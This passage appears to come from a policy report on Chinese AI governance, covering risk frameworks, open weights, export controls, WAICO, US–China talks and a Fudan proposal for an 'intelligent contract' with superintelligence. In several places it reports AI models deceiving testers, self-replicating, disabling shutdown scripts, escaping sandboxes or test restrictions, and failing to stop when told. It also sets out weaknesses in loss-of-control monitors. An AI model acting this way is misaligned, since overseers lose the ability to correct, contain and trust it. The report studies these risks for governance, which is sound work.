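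China has no general AI law either. Officials have preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws, as in the 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law, which in Concordia AI's reading put no new duties on AI developers. Scholars have drafted laws of their own, the best known being the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, from a group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Cheung and Wang stress that it has always been labelled an "expert draft for suggestions", and that neither the legislature nor the State Council asked for it. Much of the academic debate had little influence on policy, according to Geopolitechs in 2025. That may be changing. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, and more expert drafts were in circulation by October, according to Concordia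 AI's *AI Safety in China*.

### Yellow lines and red lines

The most precise Chinese thresholds come from outside the regulator. In 2025 the state-backed research institute Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that runs without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

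Each danger has two thresholds, a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks an unacceptable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and restrict who can use the model. Past the red line, development or deployment should stop. The thresholds are based on what the lab calls the AI-45° Law, the idea that safety and capability should rise together, like a 45-degree line on a graph.

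An early round of tests found every recent frontier model in the green or yellow zone and none past a red line. Those tests predate Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, and its rivals, so the result is reassuring only about older models. Unlike AI Plus, the framework sets a condition under which work stops. But it is voluntary, and a developer under commercial pressure could dispute the test or move the red line.

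Concordia also tracks how the risks change over time. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes Concordia's monitoring platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform gives models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, a risk index in each of four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In the first results, the indices had risen sharply in all four over a year.

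The 2026 results were worse. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and reported in August that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in the tests between versions could explain some of that rise, and a severalfold rise in an index doesn't make a disaster several times as likely. The gap reported in May between misuse and loss of control is harder to dismiss. Developers hear from customers, journalists and police when someone misuses a model, which gives them a reason to fix it, but so far few outsiders would notice a model that deceives its testers.

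### Why Chinese companies give models away

Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing supports the release of open-weight models because they suit a country short of chips. It does so even though such models look like the least controllable kind of AI, since a company can't take back weights it has published. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's compute, which put it about two years behind. Developers all over the world improve published models on their own hardware, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to them. The chipmakers need the help, since by Liang's estimate it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. The American government, which can restrict chip exports, has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

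Companies also have commercial reasons to release open weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also called Z.ai), says the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed minds at his firm, which had kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Openness also helps with distrust among American customers. Without it, he says, "people just don't accept your API" (paid access to a model on the company's own servers). Webster adds that a firm with few chips struggles to serve all its users while it trains its next model, and open weights let others serve some of them.

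There is also a diplomatic benefit. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept" Chinese technical standards as well.

Chinese firms have no fixed doctrine of open release. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. If open release stopped helping their business, some firms would probably abandon it without government pressure.

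### The risks of open release

TC260 first warned about open weights in version 2.0, saying they make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". It proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. Version 3.0 adds that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. The same entry criticises closed models because their rules are secret and outsiders can't easily audit them. Criticising both kinds suits a country whose companies lead in open models, but it has some basis. Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, because more restricted American models were less useful for the job.

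Recent tests are still worrying. American and British government evaluators rated leading Chinese models well below the best American ones at hacking, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. In August, K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly places GLM-5.2 a few months behind the best American models in capability and much further behind in safety.

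Beijing has not stepped in, perhaps because officials see little immediate danger from open models. Webster doubts that they fear dissidents using the models, because anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience would still face identity checks and surveillance. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration of AI-assisted bioweapons could change their minds. For now, China's lag may reassure them. In August 2026 he estimated that the leading open Chinese models were about six months behind the American ones, so Americans would probably encounter a new danger first and China would have time to block the next release. An engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang two more reasons not to worry. Few people have the computers to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, he said, and the US government already has access to better models.

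Both arguments get weaker as the gap closes and models become cheaper to run. The first also depends on American companies noticing a danger early and telling the world about it. Even then, the warning would come too late for any Chinese model whose weights were already public.

Some companies now release their models in stages. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Concordia reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in early September, and according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), anyone could download it by 22 October. A delay gives testers time to find problems and defenders time to patch their software, but it only helps if the company is willing to withhold the weights when the tests go badly.

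Several Chinese legal scholars want the state to decide which AI technology can be released openly. At a Supreme People's Court round table in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology, frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and technology central to national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of any model weights that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security holes in computer systems. By July the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models.

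### The export controls of October 2026

The ministry published its draft on 16 October, together with the science ministry, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI, and the public had until 15 November to comment. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and the spokesperson's interview give the main cases:

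| Technology or form of export | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| AI that writes and mutates malicious code | Ban |
| Core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data | Ban |
| Core technology of agents for defence or critical infrastructure | Ban |
| AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities | Restriction |
| A restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Restriction |
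| A restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Open-source release of restricted technology | Automatic licence |
| Use of a restricted model through an API or app | No control |
| Technology already in the public domain | No control |

So the draft is milder than Chen's scheme. Companies would have to file paperwork before openly releasing a frontier model, but the ministry promises approval almost as soon as they file. An interim duty to register certain exports began on the day of the announcement, and by 22 October the model developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Concordia told its readers that the new rules were "not the end of open weight".

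The draft would still give officials advance notice of important releases, and they could tighten the automatic licence whenever they chose. Much also depends on how they classify a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking. If they count it as malicious-code technology, the ban could cover the best open models within one or two model generations. If they count only purpose-built hacking tools, the ban will miss most of the danger, because hacking ability comes with general programming skill.

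The pattern of controls fits a concern about leakage better than one about rogue AI. Deploying a model on a foreign customer's server faces more scrutiny than deploying it on the company's own cloud, though a misaligned model could do harm from either. Access through an API, which lets the developer monitor users and cut them off, is not controlled.

### Is "safety" a polite word for censorship?

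Critics of Chinese AI policy have a strong case here. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. In its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), Human Rights in China (HRIC) points to the "extensive political and ideological controls" on generative AI in the country and sees the Party as trying to shape AI rules worldwide. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights, so foreign users who download the models get it too.

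The official texts make the two kinds of safety hard to separate. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 describes the danger of someone using prompts to bypass a model's guardrails as one of "illegal information", a category that in China includes political speech. In a commentary on version 2.0 reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. A foreign government that signed a statement in favour of "safe and controllable" AI would be endorsing all three, though it might have meant to endorse only the last.

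The usual reply is that Chinese attention to frontier risks has grown and is sincere. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that AI safety has risen much higher on the government's agenda, largely because the technology has advanced, though officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. The three frameworks support this reply. A standards committee concerned only with censorship would have little reason to describe models that sabotage their own shutdown or hide their abilities from evaluators. The frameworks also don't seem to be a show for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, partly because the CAC released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event and not at the UN General Assembly a week later. In July 2026, Xi Jinping also spoke of keeping AI under human control.

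The critics are right about China's priorities, since binding rules cover political content, but the dangers of frontier models are also being addressed, mostly through voluntary frameworks, guidelines and a draft. Regulators can already make companies test chatbots for political content before launch, and could require them to test for weapons knowledge too. But checks on what a chatbot tells the public would not catch a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory before its release.

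## What international order does Beijing propose for AI?

Beijing proposes an order in which every government makes its own rules for AI, the United Nations is the common forum, and richer countries help poorer ones catch up. Chinese leaders have added to this proposal in stages since 2023, and in July 2026 they founded an organisation in Shanghai to promote it. They also want countries to cooperate to prevent loss of control over AI, but have given few specifics. The most definite steps on this have come in talks with the United States, outside the new organisation.

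### From principles to a to-do list

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023 at a Beijing summit on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It says that all countries should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and that companies selling AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of their customers' countries. It also objects to exclusive blocs and barriers to technology, a pointed complaint because Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China the day before. On safety, it calls for testing graded by risk and for AI to stay under human control, and it supports UN talks about an international institution to govern AI.

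The Action Plan of July 2025 expanded these principles into 13 points. Chinese officials released it at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text. Most of it resembles an international version of AI Plus. It calls on countries to build data centres and clean power, share data and open-source software, agree on technical standards, and use AI in factories, farms, hospitals and schools.

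Only one of the thirteen points is mainly about safety. It asks countries to study risks promptly, grade them, test AI systems, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. The drafters don't name a body to do any of this or set a date. In the point about helping poorer countries, they propose platforms for the mutual recognition of security assessments, so that one country could accept another's test results. This may matter more in practice, because most governments don't have the staff to test advanced models themselves and would otherwise have to trust the developer. The drafters also want "non-sensitive" technical resources to flow freely. That qualifier left China room for the export controls it drafted fifteen months later.

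### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for openness, meaning open-source AI and its use throughout industry. On safety, he said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that countries need laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it under human control. He also said AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations. Finally, he wanted countries to coordinate their strategies, rules and standards, and to help the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

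Near the end he returned to the dangers and asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's forum on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, calls this his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in the same forum how early in the speech he raised risk. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end or give it only a perfunctory mention. Lu thinks officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and have taken it more seriously as those models have approached the frontier.

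Arcesati is less sure that Xi is worried about misaligned AI. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to define human control as preserving human judgement and power in general, which is a much wider concern than whether a model obeys its developers.

The speech fits either reading. Xi ended his point about safety by asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", so the same paragraph covers AI that escapes human control and, by implication, American limits on chip sales. He gave no threshold at which anyone should stop, and hoped that the "fine steed of AI" would gallop with both speed and stability. But two months later, TC260's framework described models that disable their own shutdown scripts, so at least some Chinese officials have loss of human control in mind.

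### What sovereignty means in these texts

In many countries, "AI sovereignty" means owning the chips, data centres and models that the country depends on. Chinese officials put more weight on a government's right to choose its own rules. The Action Plan calls for digital governance that respects "national sovereignty and development differences", and in July 2026 China's internet regulator published an initiative on AI agents with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Under this principle, a government that makes chatbots follow its political line has as much right to its rules as one that protects free speech.

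Beijing gives the UN a central role partly because each member has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority. The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, has also agreed on AI principles, but China and the developing world had no vote on them. The Action Plan calls the UN the "main channel" for helping developing countries catch up, and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on its governance. A year later, Xi spoke only of recognising the UN's "important role". The milder wording may not be significant, but by then China had its own organisation to promote.

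In Beijing's view, poorer countries are entitled to develop AI and to receive help from others. Xi warned against creating "new historical injustice", and promised 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These offers are modest, since the training comes to fewer than ten places a year for each developing country and his list included no chips or data centres.

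The objection to "overstretching" national security is the part aimed most directly at Washington, but it also appeals to countries that have no quarrel with the US. In June 2026 the American government briefly barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that adversaries could get around its safeguards. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on US–China talks, suggests that the order may have pushed companies and leaders elsewhere towards Chinese open models, which the US government cannot switch off.

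China has since made the complaint harder to sustain by drafting its own export controls in October, also partly on national security grounds. Beijing can reply that its controls are narrower than the American ones, but by drafting them it has conceded that a country may sometimes withhold AI to protect itself, so the only remaining dispute is how often a country may do so.

Critics' more basic complaint is that this is an order for states and gives individuals little protection from their own governments. The phrase "human rights" appears in neither the Action Plan nor Xi's speech. The Action Plan does cover privacy, discrimination and the interests of women and children. But someone whose government uses AI to watch them would have nobody to appeal to, and a foreign government that took up the case would probably be told it was interfering. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, by contrast,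 has human rights and democracy in its title. This difference gives some weight to Human Rights in China's worry about the Party's influence on AI rules abroad.

The critics are right about the texts. A UN-centred order could include human rights, since the UN has its own human rights treaties and bodies, but Chinese officials have not chosen to build on them. There is also reason to doubt that Beijing would apply its principle evenly. Johanna Costigan, in the same DigiChina forum, gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters to depend less on Chinese models. This is a clear case of using AI to protect a distinct culture, but she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it.

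### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its members commit to upholding the UN Charter.

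Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, gives the membership by region:

| Region | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Africa | 10 countries |
| Asia | 12 countries besides China, among them Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |

Including China, 29 countries have signed. The US has not, so the organisation has no authority over the companies that build the most capable models. Xinhua's account of the agreement does not mention any power to inspect laboratories, license models or penalise members. It also omits the organs, voting rules and budget, which will determine whether the other 28 members can outvote China, the host. Xinhua calls the signatories founding members, but countries usually have to ratify a treaty after signing it, and legislatures can take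 years to do so.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the US over global rules, and as "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning its models, software and hardware together. Officials from poorer countries could train in China, go home to a cooperation centre that uses Chinese systems, and adopt the technical standards those systems already meet. Schaefer admits that the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to govern technology, because many developing countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in writing. She is waiting for a wider range of members before calling it a success.

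WAICO's defenders stress representation. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thinks it could become a leading institution for AI. Both men were guests at the launch, and Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, chose the quotations. But Guterres has a point, and it applies to most Anglophone plans too. In Plan A, for example, the US and China settle the terms before other countries join.

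Schaefer and Guterres could both be right, because a country can get useful training and storm warnings from WAICO and still end up dependent on Chinese suppliers. Open weights reduce that dependence, since a government that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a quarrel with Beijing. But it would still need a supplier for the next model, and possibly for chips.

### An expert report with a more ambitious design

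If every state chooses its own rules, some will choose weak ones, and an AI system that escapes in one country can do damage in all of them. Official Chinese texts don't really resolve this problem. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) comes closer to doing so. Zeng Yi works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, and published it in November 2025.

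The report isn't government policy, but some of its contributors came from state research institutes and state-owned telecoms companies. Others were from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the model developer MiniMax, or were academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia. The writing group included a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment", the alignment of AI more capable than people. The report uses Xi's slogan of a "community with a shared future for humankind" and blames export controls and a "zero-sum game mindset" for making cooperation harder.

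Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that no government can contain the risks alone, because data, algorithms and models all cross borders. They point to a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but these figures come from a monitor that relies on news coverage, so part of the increase must reflect greater press interest. They argue more persuasively that the world has no quick, coordinated way to respond to an AI emergency, because nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come, countries differ widely in what they can do and what they want, responsibilities are unclear, and geopolitics gets in the way.

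To design one, they look at four existing institutions:

| Institution | How it works | What an AI version could provide |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspections combined with technical help | Evaluation that other countries can trust |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Repeated scientific assessments | A shared view of uncertain risks |
| World Trade Organization | Binding settlement of disputes | A way to enforce common rules |
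| World Health Organization | Duties to report outbreaks and trace their source | Early warning and emergency response |

An organisation with all of these functions would be much closer to a regime for frontier AI than WAICO is so far. It would provide internationally the early warning and emergency response mentioned in Xi's speech, and would also have inspectors and judges.

But each of the four models has well-known weaknesses, most of which stem from national sovereignty. The nuclear inspectors mainly visit countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas AI inspectors would have to start with the two strongest powers. The trade body's appeals court stopped hearing cases in 2019 after the US blocked the appointment of judges. The health regulations are legally binding, but the WHO can't force a government to report an outbreak promptly, as the arguments over the first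 weeks of Covid-19 showed. The climate panel takes five years or more to complete each full assessment, which is far too long for a technology that changes every few months.

Reporting is probably the easiest of the four functions to begin with, since a government can warn others about an accident without letting inspectors into its laboratories. Nuclear powers already do this under a convention on the early notification of accidents. Reporting is also the function on which China and the US have made some progress.

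### Where the US–China dialogue stands

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Xi and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society reports that the Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, mainly because the people who ran them were generalists without technical expertise or authority over frontier models.

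Xi and Donald Trump restarted talks on AI at their Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. The two sides held the first session of the new dialogue in September, during trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

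The two governments have often described the same meetings differently:

| Summit in 2026 | Beijing's account | Washington's account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Announced a dialogue on AI | No parallel statement in the following weeks |
| Washington, September | An "AI Dialogue", to meet in November | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet by November |
| Shenzhen, November | Xi asked for coordination on AI's security risks and for human control | The leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions |

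*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September statements, which differ less than they appear to. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the White House had not agreed to negotiate about superhuman systems.

The Shenzhen difference is more serious. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the military agreement on the word of Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who spoke the day after the 19 November summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention it. If both sides accept the commitment, it goes further than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involve" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that one switched the system on. Trump also warned in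 the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

On 24 November, Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, still described the November round as scheduled for that month. In a column published alongside, Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent seems open to that. In a speech reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release.

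Chinese hopes for the round were more detailed. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the negotiations and set out the agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted other countries to have a voice.

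This agenda is sensible and more precise than anything in Xi's speech, but Asia Society doubts that either government is equipped to carry it out. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing frontier models but can't regulate them, while the agencies with more power know less. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily. In China, at least eight ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate frontier models. The new dialogue has also grown out of trade talks, under a treasury secretary with a small staff, so it could repeat Geneva's mistake of relying on generalists.

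Asia Society expects progress to take a year or two and to start with narrow subjects. It thinks weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest, because neither country wants other states or terrorist groups to get help making them. Hacking is harder, since each government suspects the other of doing it. In the most optimistic version, loss of control comes last.

The incident channel could still be useful before then, but both governments would have reason to hesitate before using it. A government that warns its rival that a model has escaped its developers also reveals how capable the model is and how poorly they guarded it. Either side might prefer to deal with the problem quietly and report it only after the danger had passed, when the other could no longer do much about it.

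## What have Chinese scholars proposed for superintelligence?

At least two proposals by Chinese scholars describe how people might live alongside superintelligence, which the government's AI Plus and Five-Year Plan do not attempt. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai proposes a contract between people and machines that both can renegotiate. Weibing Wang, in a plan of about 120 pages, proposes splitting superhuman AI into many systems that check one another and have no say over their own rules. Better-connected scholars, such as Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, have concentrated on pace, safety research and regulation.

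### The Fudan reports

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan, has led three reports on superintelligence in fifteen months. The first, *ASI: Minority Report* (2025), argued that the subject deserved serious attention. Yang's team traced the idea from I. J. Good's 1964 writing on an "ultraintelligent machine" to recent warnings by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. They thought most people still saw superintelligence as science fiction, although leading researchers had started treating it as a practical problem.

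The 2025 report named three routes to superintelligence: AGI, AI with a physical body, and "interactive intelligence". It discussed risks including systems that copy themselves or resist being shut down. Yang complained that the usual technical remedies amounted to "governing technology with technology", and wanted ethics to play a larger part. The report also suggested a contract between people and machines, but only sketched the idea.

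The two 2026 reports develop that suggestion. *Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (CGAIG 2026), from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, calls for society to move from the social contract to an "intelligent contract" that all parties can renegotiate as equals. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang 2026) sets out the proposal in full. Fudan released Yang's report at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day Xi Jinping spoke there.

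### Three premises the Fudan team rejects

Yang and colleagues say that most writing about AI risk rests on three mistaken premises. The first is that AI develops continuously, from narrow systems through general ones to superintelligence. In an earlier article in *Social Sciences in China*, Yang compared AI's actual development to a cracked rock that hasn't quite split. In this view, AI changes from a tool into an agent, then into something that has knowledge of its own. The team calls the arrival of superintelligence a "leap of being" because people then share the world with a new kind of actor.

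The second premise is that AI comes in levels. Google DeepMind ranks systems by ability, and the EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four classes of risk. The team objects that such schemes look tidy on paper but fail in practice. As evidence, they point out that the EU had to postpone its high-risk rules because the technical standards weren't ready. The delay shows that standards are slow to write, but it doesn't show that sorting risks by severity is a mistake.

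The third is that AI is a tool. The team argues that people who think so will look for misuse and malfunction and miss the ways AI changes its users. Their main example is a 36-year-old American who killed himself in 2025, about two months after becoming emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot. His father has sued Google. The team borrows from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes human life as taking place inside shared "spheres", such as a couple or a nation. A person and a chatbot can form a sphere too, and the team calls a risk that grows inside such a relationship a "spherical risk".

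This idea is useful because an ordinary test of a model's answers could easily miss harm that builds up over weeks of conversation. But the Gemini example works against the first part of the argument. Gemini is not a superintelligence, so if it can already create spherical risks, these risks don't begin with a leap of being. They look more like an existing problem that gets worse as AI improves, which is roughly what a believer in continuity would expect.

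Yang and colleagues also define superintelligence unusually, as a system that has first-person experience and self-awareness and knows how to preserve itself. Most Anglophone plans leave consciousness out, because a system could outthink everyone and escape control without feeling anything. A contract with a system that feels nothing might still be useful, but it would be hard to say what the system gained from it.

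### Why a contract?

Yang and colleagues start from Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who thought people gave up some of their freedom to a sovereign to escape a war of all against all. The team calls this a negative contract, and thinks alliances between countries work the same way. Parties join because of fear and scarcity, and any party that becomes strong enough will leave, which a superintelligence would be from the beginning.

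They want a positive contract instead, one that people and machines keep because it helps them live well. It is unrelated to the "smart contracts" used with cryptocurrencies, which are programs that execute automatically. The team considers those neither smart nor contracts, because they leave no room for interpretation or for dealing fairly with a breach.

If a system discriminates or causes a disaster, the contract would also give the public a recognised right to blame it and the companies behind it, demand an explanation and reopen the terms. The team takes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that blame depends on what people owe one another. These rights could apply to today's companies without any theory of superintelligence.

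### How people would settle a conflict

The engineering part of the report describes a loop with five steps:

1. The system monitors its own interactions.
2. It measures how far a situation departs from what its ethical settings cover.
3. If it finds two commands that contradict each other, it isolates them and stops.
4. A human committee decides.
5. The decision goes back into the system as a new rule.

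For the second step, Yang and colleagues propose an index of "moral friction". AI language models work by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and the prediction error (or loss) is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The monitor compares the system's loss with that of a well-calibrated reference model and adds up the differences:

*F = sum over all tokens of (system's loss − reference model's loss)*

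When *F* passes a threshold, the system sends the case for review. The report's sample code sets the threshold at 0.5, presumably as a placeholder, since a single token could trigger a review. If the system gave the next token a probability of 25% and the reference model gave it 50%, the difference in loss would be about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

A more basic problem is that the index measures how surprising a text is, which is only loosely related to how hard a moral question is. It might flag a request because it is in a rare dialect and miss a wicked one in ordinary language. The index also needs a reference model that predicts better than the system being supervised, and nobody would have one for a superintelligence. With a weaker reference model, the differences would tend to be negative and so would not trigger an alarm.

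The third step is better thought out. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a system told both to enter a house to save a life and to stay out to protect privacy could in principle justify any action. Yang and colleagues instead use a logic with four values: true, false, both and neither. The system marks the conflicting commands as "both" and suspends its decision. A second program checks whether the two rules serve the same higher goal. If it can't prove that they do, a small language model explains the problem to the committee in plain words.

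The committee would include philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public, and its decision would be final. CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026) presents the committee as the guarantee that people keep the last word. But someone trapped in a burning house can't wait for a committee to meet. This process could work for slow decisions, such as a hospital's rules for allocating beds. The committee's rulings would also cover similar emergencies later, but they wouldn't help with the first emergency of each kind. The process also relies on the system to stop when told, which recent models have not always done.

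### The "Ethicist AI"

Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" as a technical answer to dangerous agents. The Fudan team's counterpart is a three-part "Ethicist AI", which would arbitrate when the contract is unclear or breaks down.

The first examines how moral opinions cluster. Yang and colleagues expect ratings of theft by people from many cultures to form a single connected cluster, which would suggest a shared judgement, and ratings of abortion to form two separate ones. The Ethicist AI would leave room in the contract for both views on abortion rather than try to merge them, because the team regards forced agreement as a kind of violence.

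The second part uses game theory to arbitrate. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own choice. In the team's example, a medical AI prioritizes young patients, while a religious AI values all lives equally. The proposed settlement gives the young priority in 80% of cases and the old in 20%, and requires the young patients who benefit to do some service for the elderly later. The team gives no payoffs from which to derive this split, so the figures are only an illustration. Stable outcomes can also be very unfair when one side is much stronger than the other, as a superintelligence would be.

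The third part tests the contract against extreme events, such as a worldwide shortage of resources or contact with aliens. If it finds a gap, it calls a constitutional convention. It can't amend the contract itself, and the team describes calling a convention as its highest power.

The convention would have four kinds of member: people with AI built into their thinking; "contract watchers", who hold the cryptographic keys and may inspect the underlying code; representatives of people who refuse enhancement and live in "ecological reserves"; and the superintelligences. Yang and colleagues give a reserve resident's vote the same weight as a superintelligence's. They argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, and a superintelligence would have no reason to obey commands from people far weaker than itself.

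It's hard to see why equal votes would give it a reason either, since it could still get more by ignoring the result. The report doesn't say how to count voters who can copy themselves, and a thousand copies of one system might claim a thousand votes. The convention is also hard to reconcile with the human committee, since people always decide in one chapter and machines vote as equals in the next. Perhaps the committee is supposed to give way to the convention. That would transfer as much power as the handover at the end of Plan A, but the report never says when it should happen or how anyone would know it was safe.

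The Ethicist AI is also supposed to pay attention to time, which Yang and colleagues illustrate with a story told by the ancient Chinese philosopher Han Fei. The physician Bian Que warns a ruler three times that his illness is spreading, from the skin to the flesh and then to the stomach. The ruler ignores him until the illness reaches the marrow, where no treatment works. Yang and colleagues want regulators to match their response to the stage of a risk, with ethical guidance early on, compulsory measures as the risk grows, and the law at the last stage. This advice is sensible, but it relies on levels and continuous change, both of which their report began by rejecting.

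### A three-year roadmap

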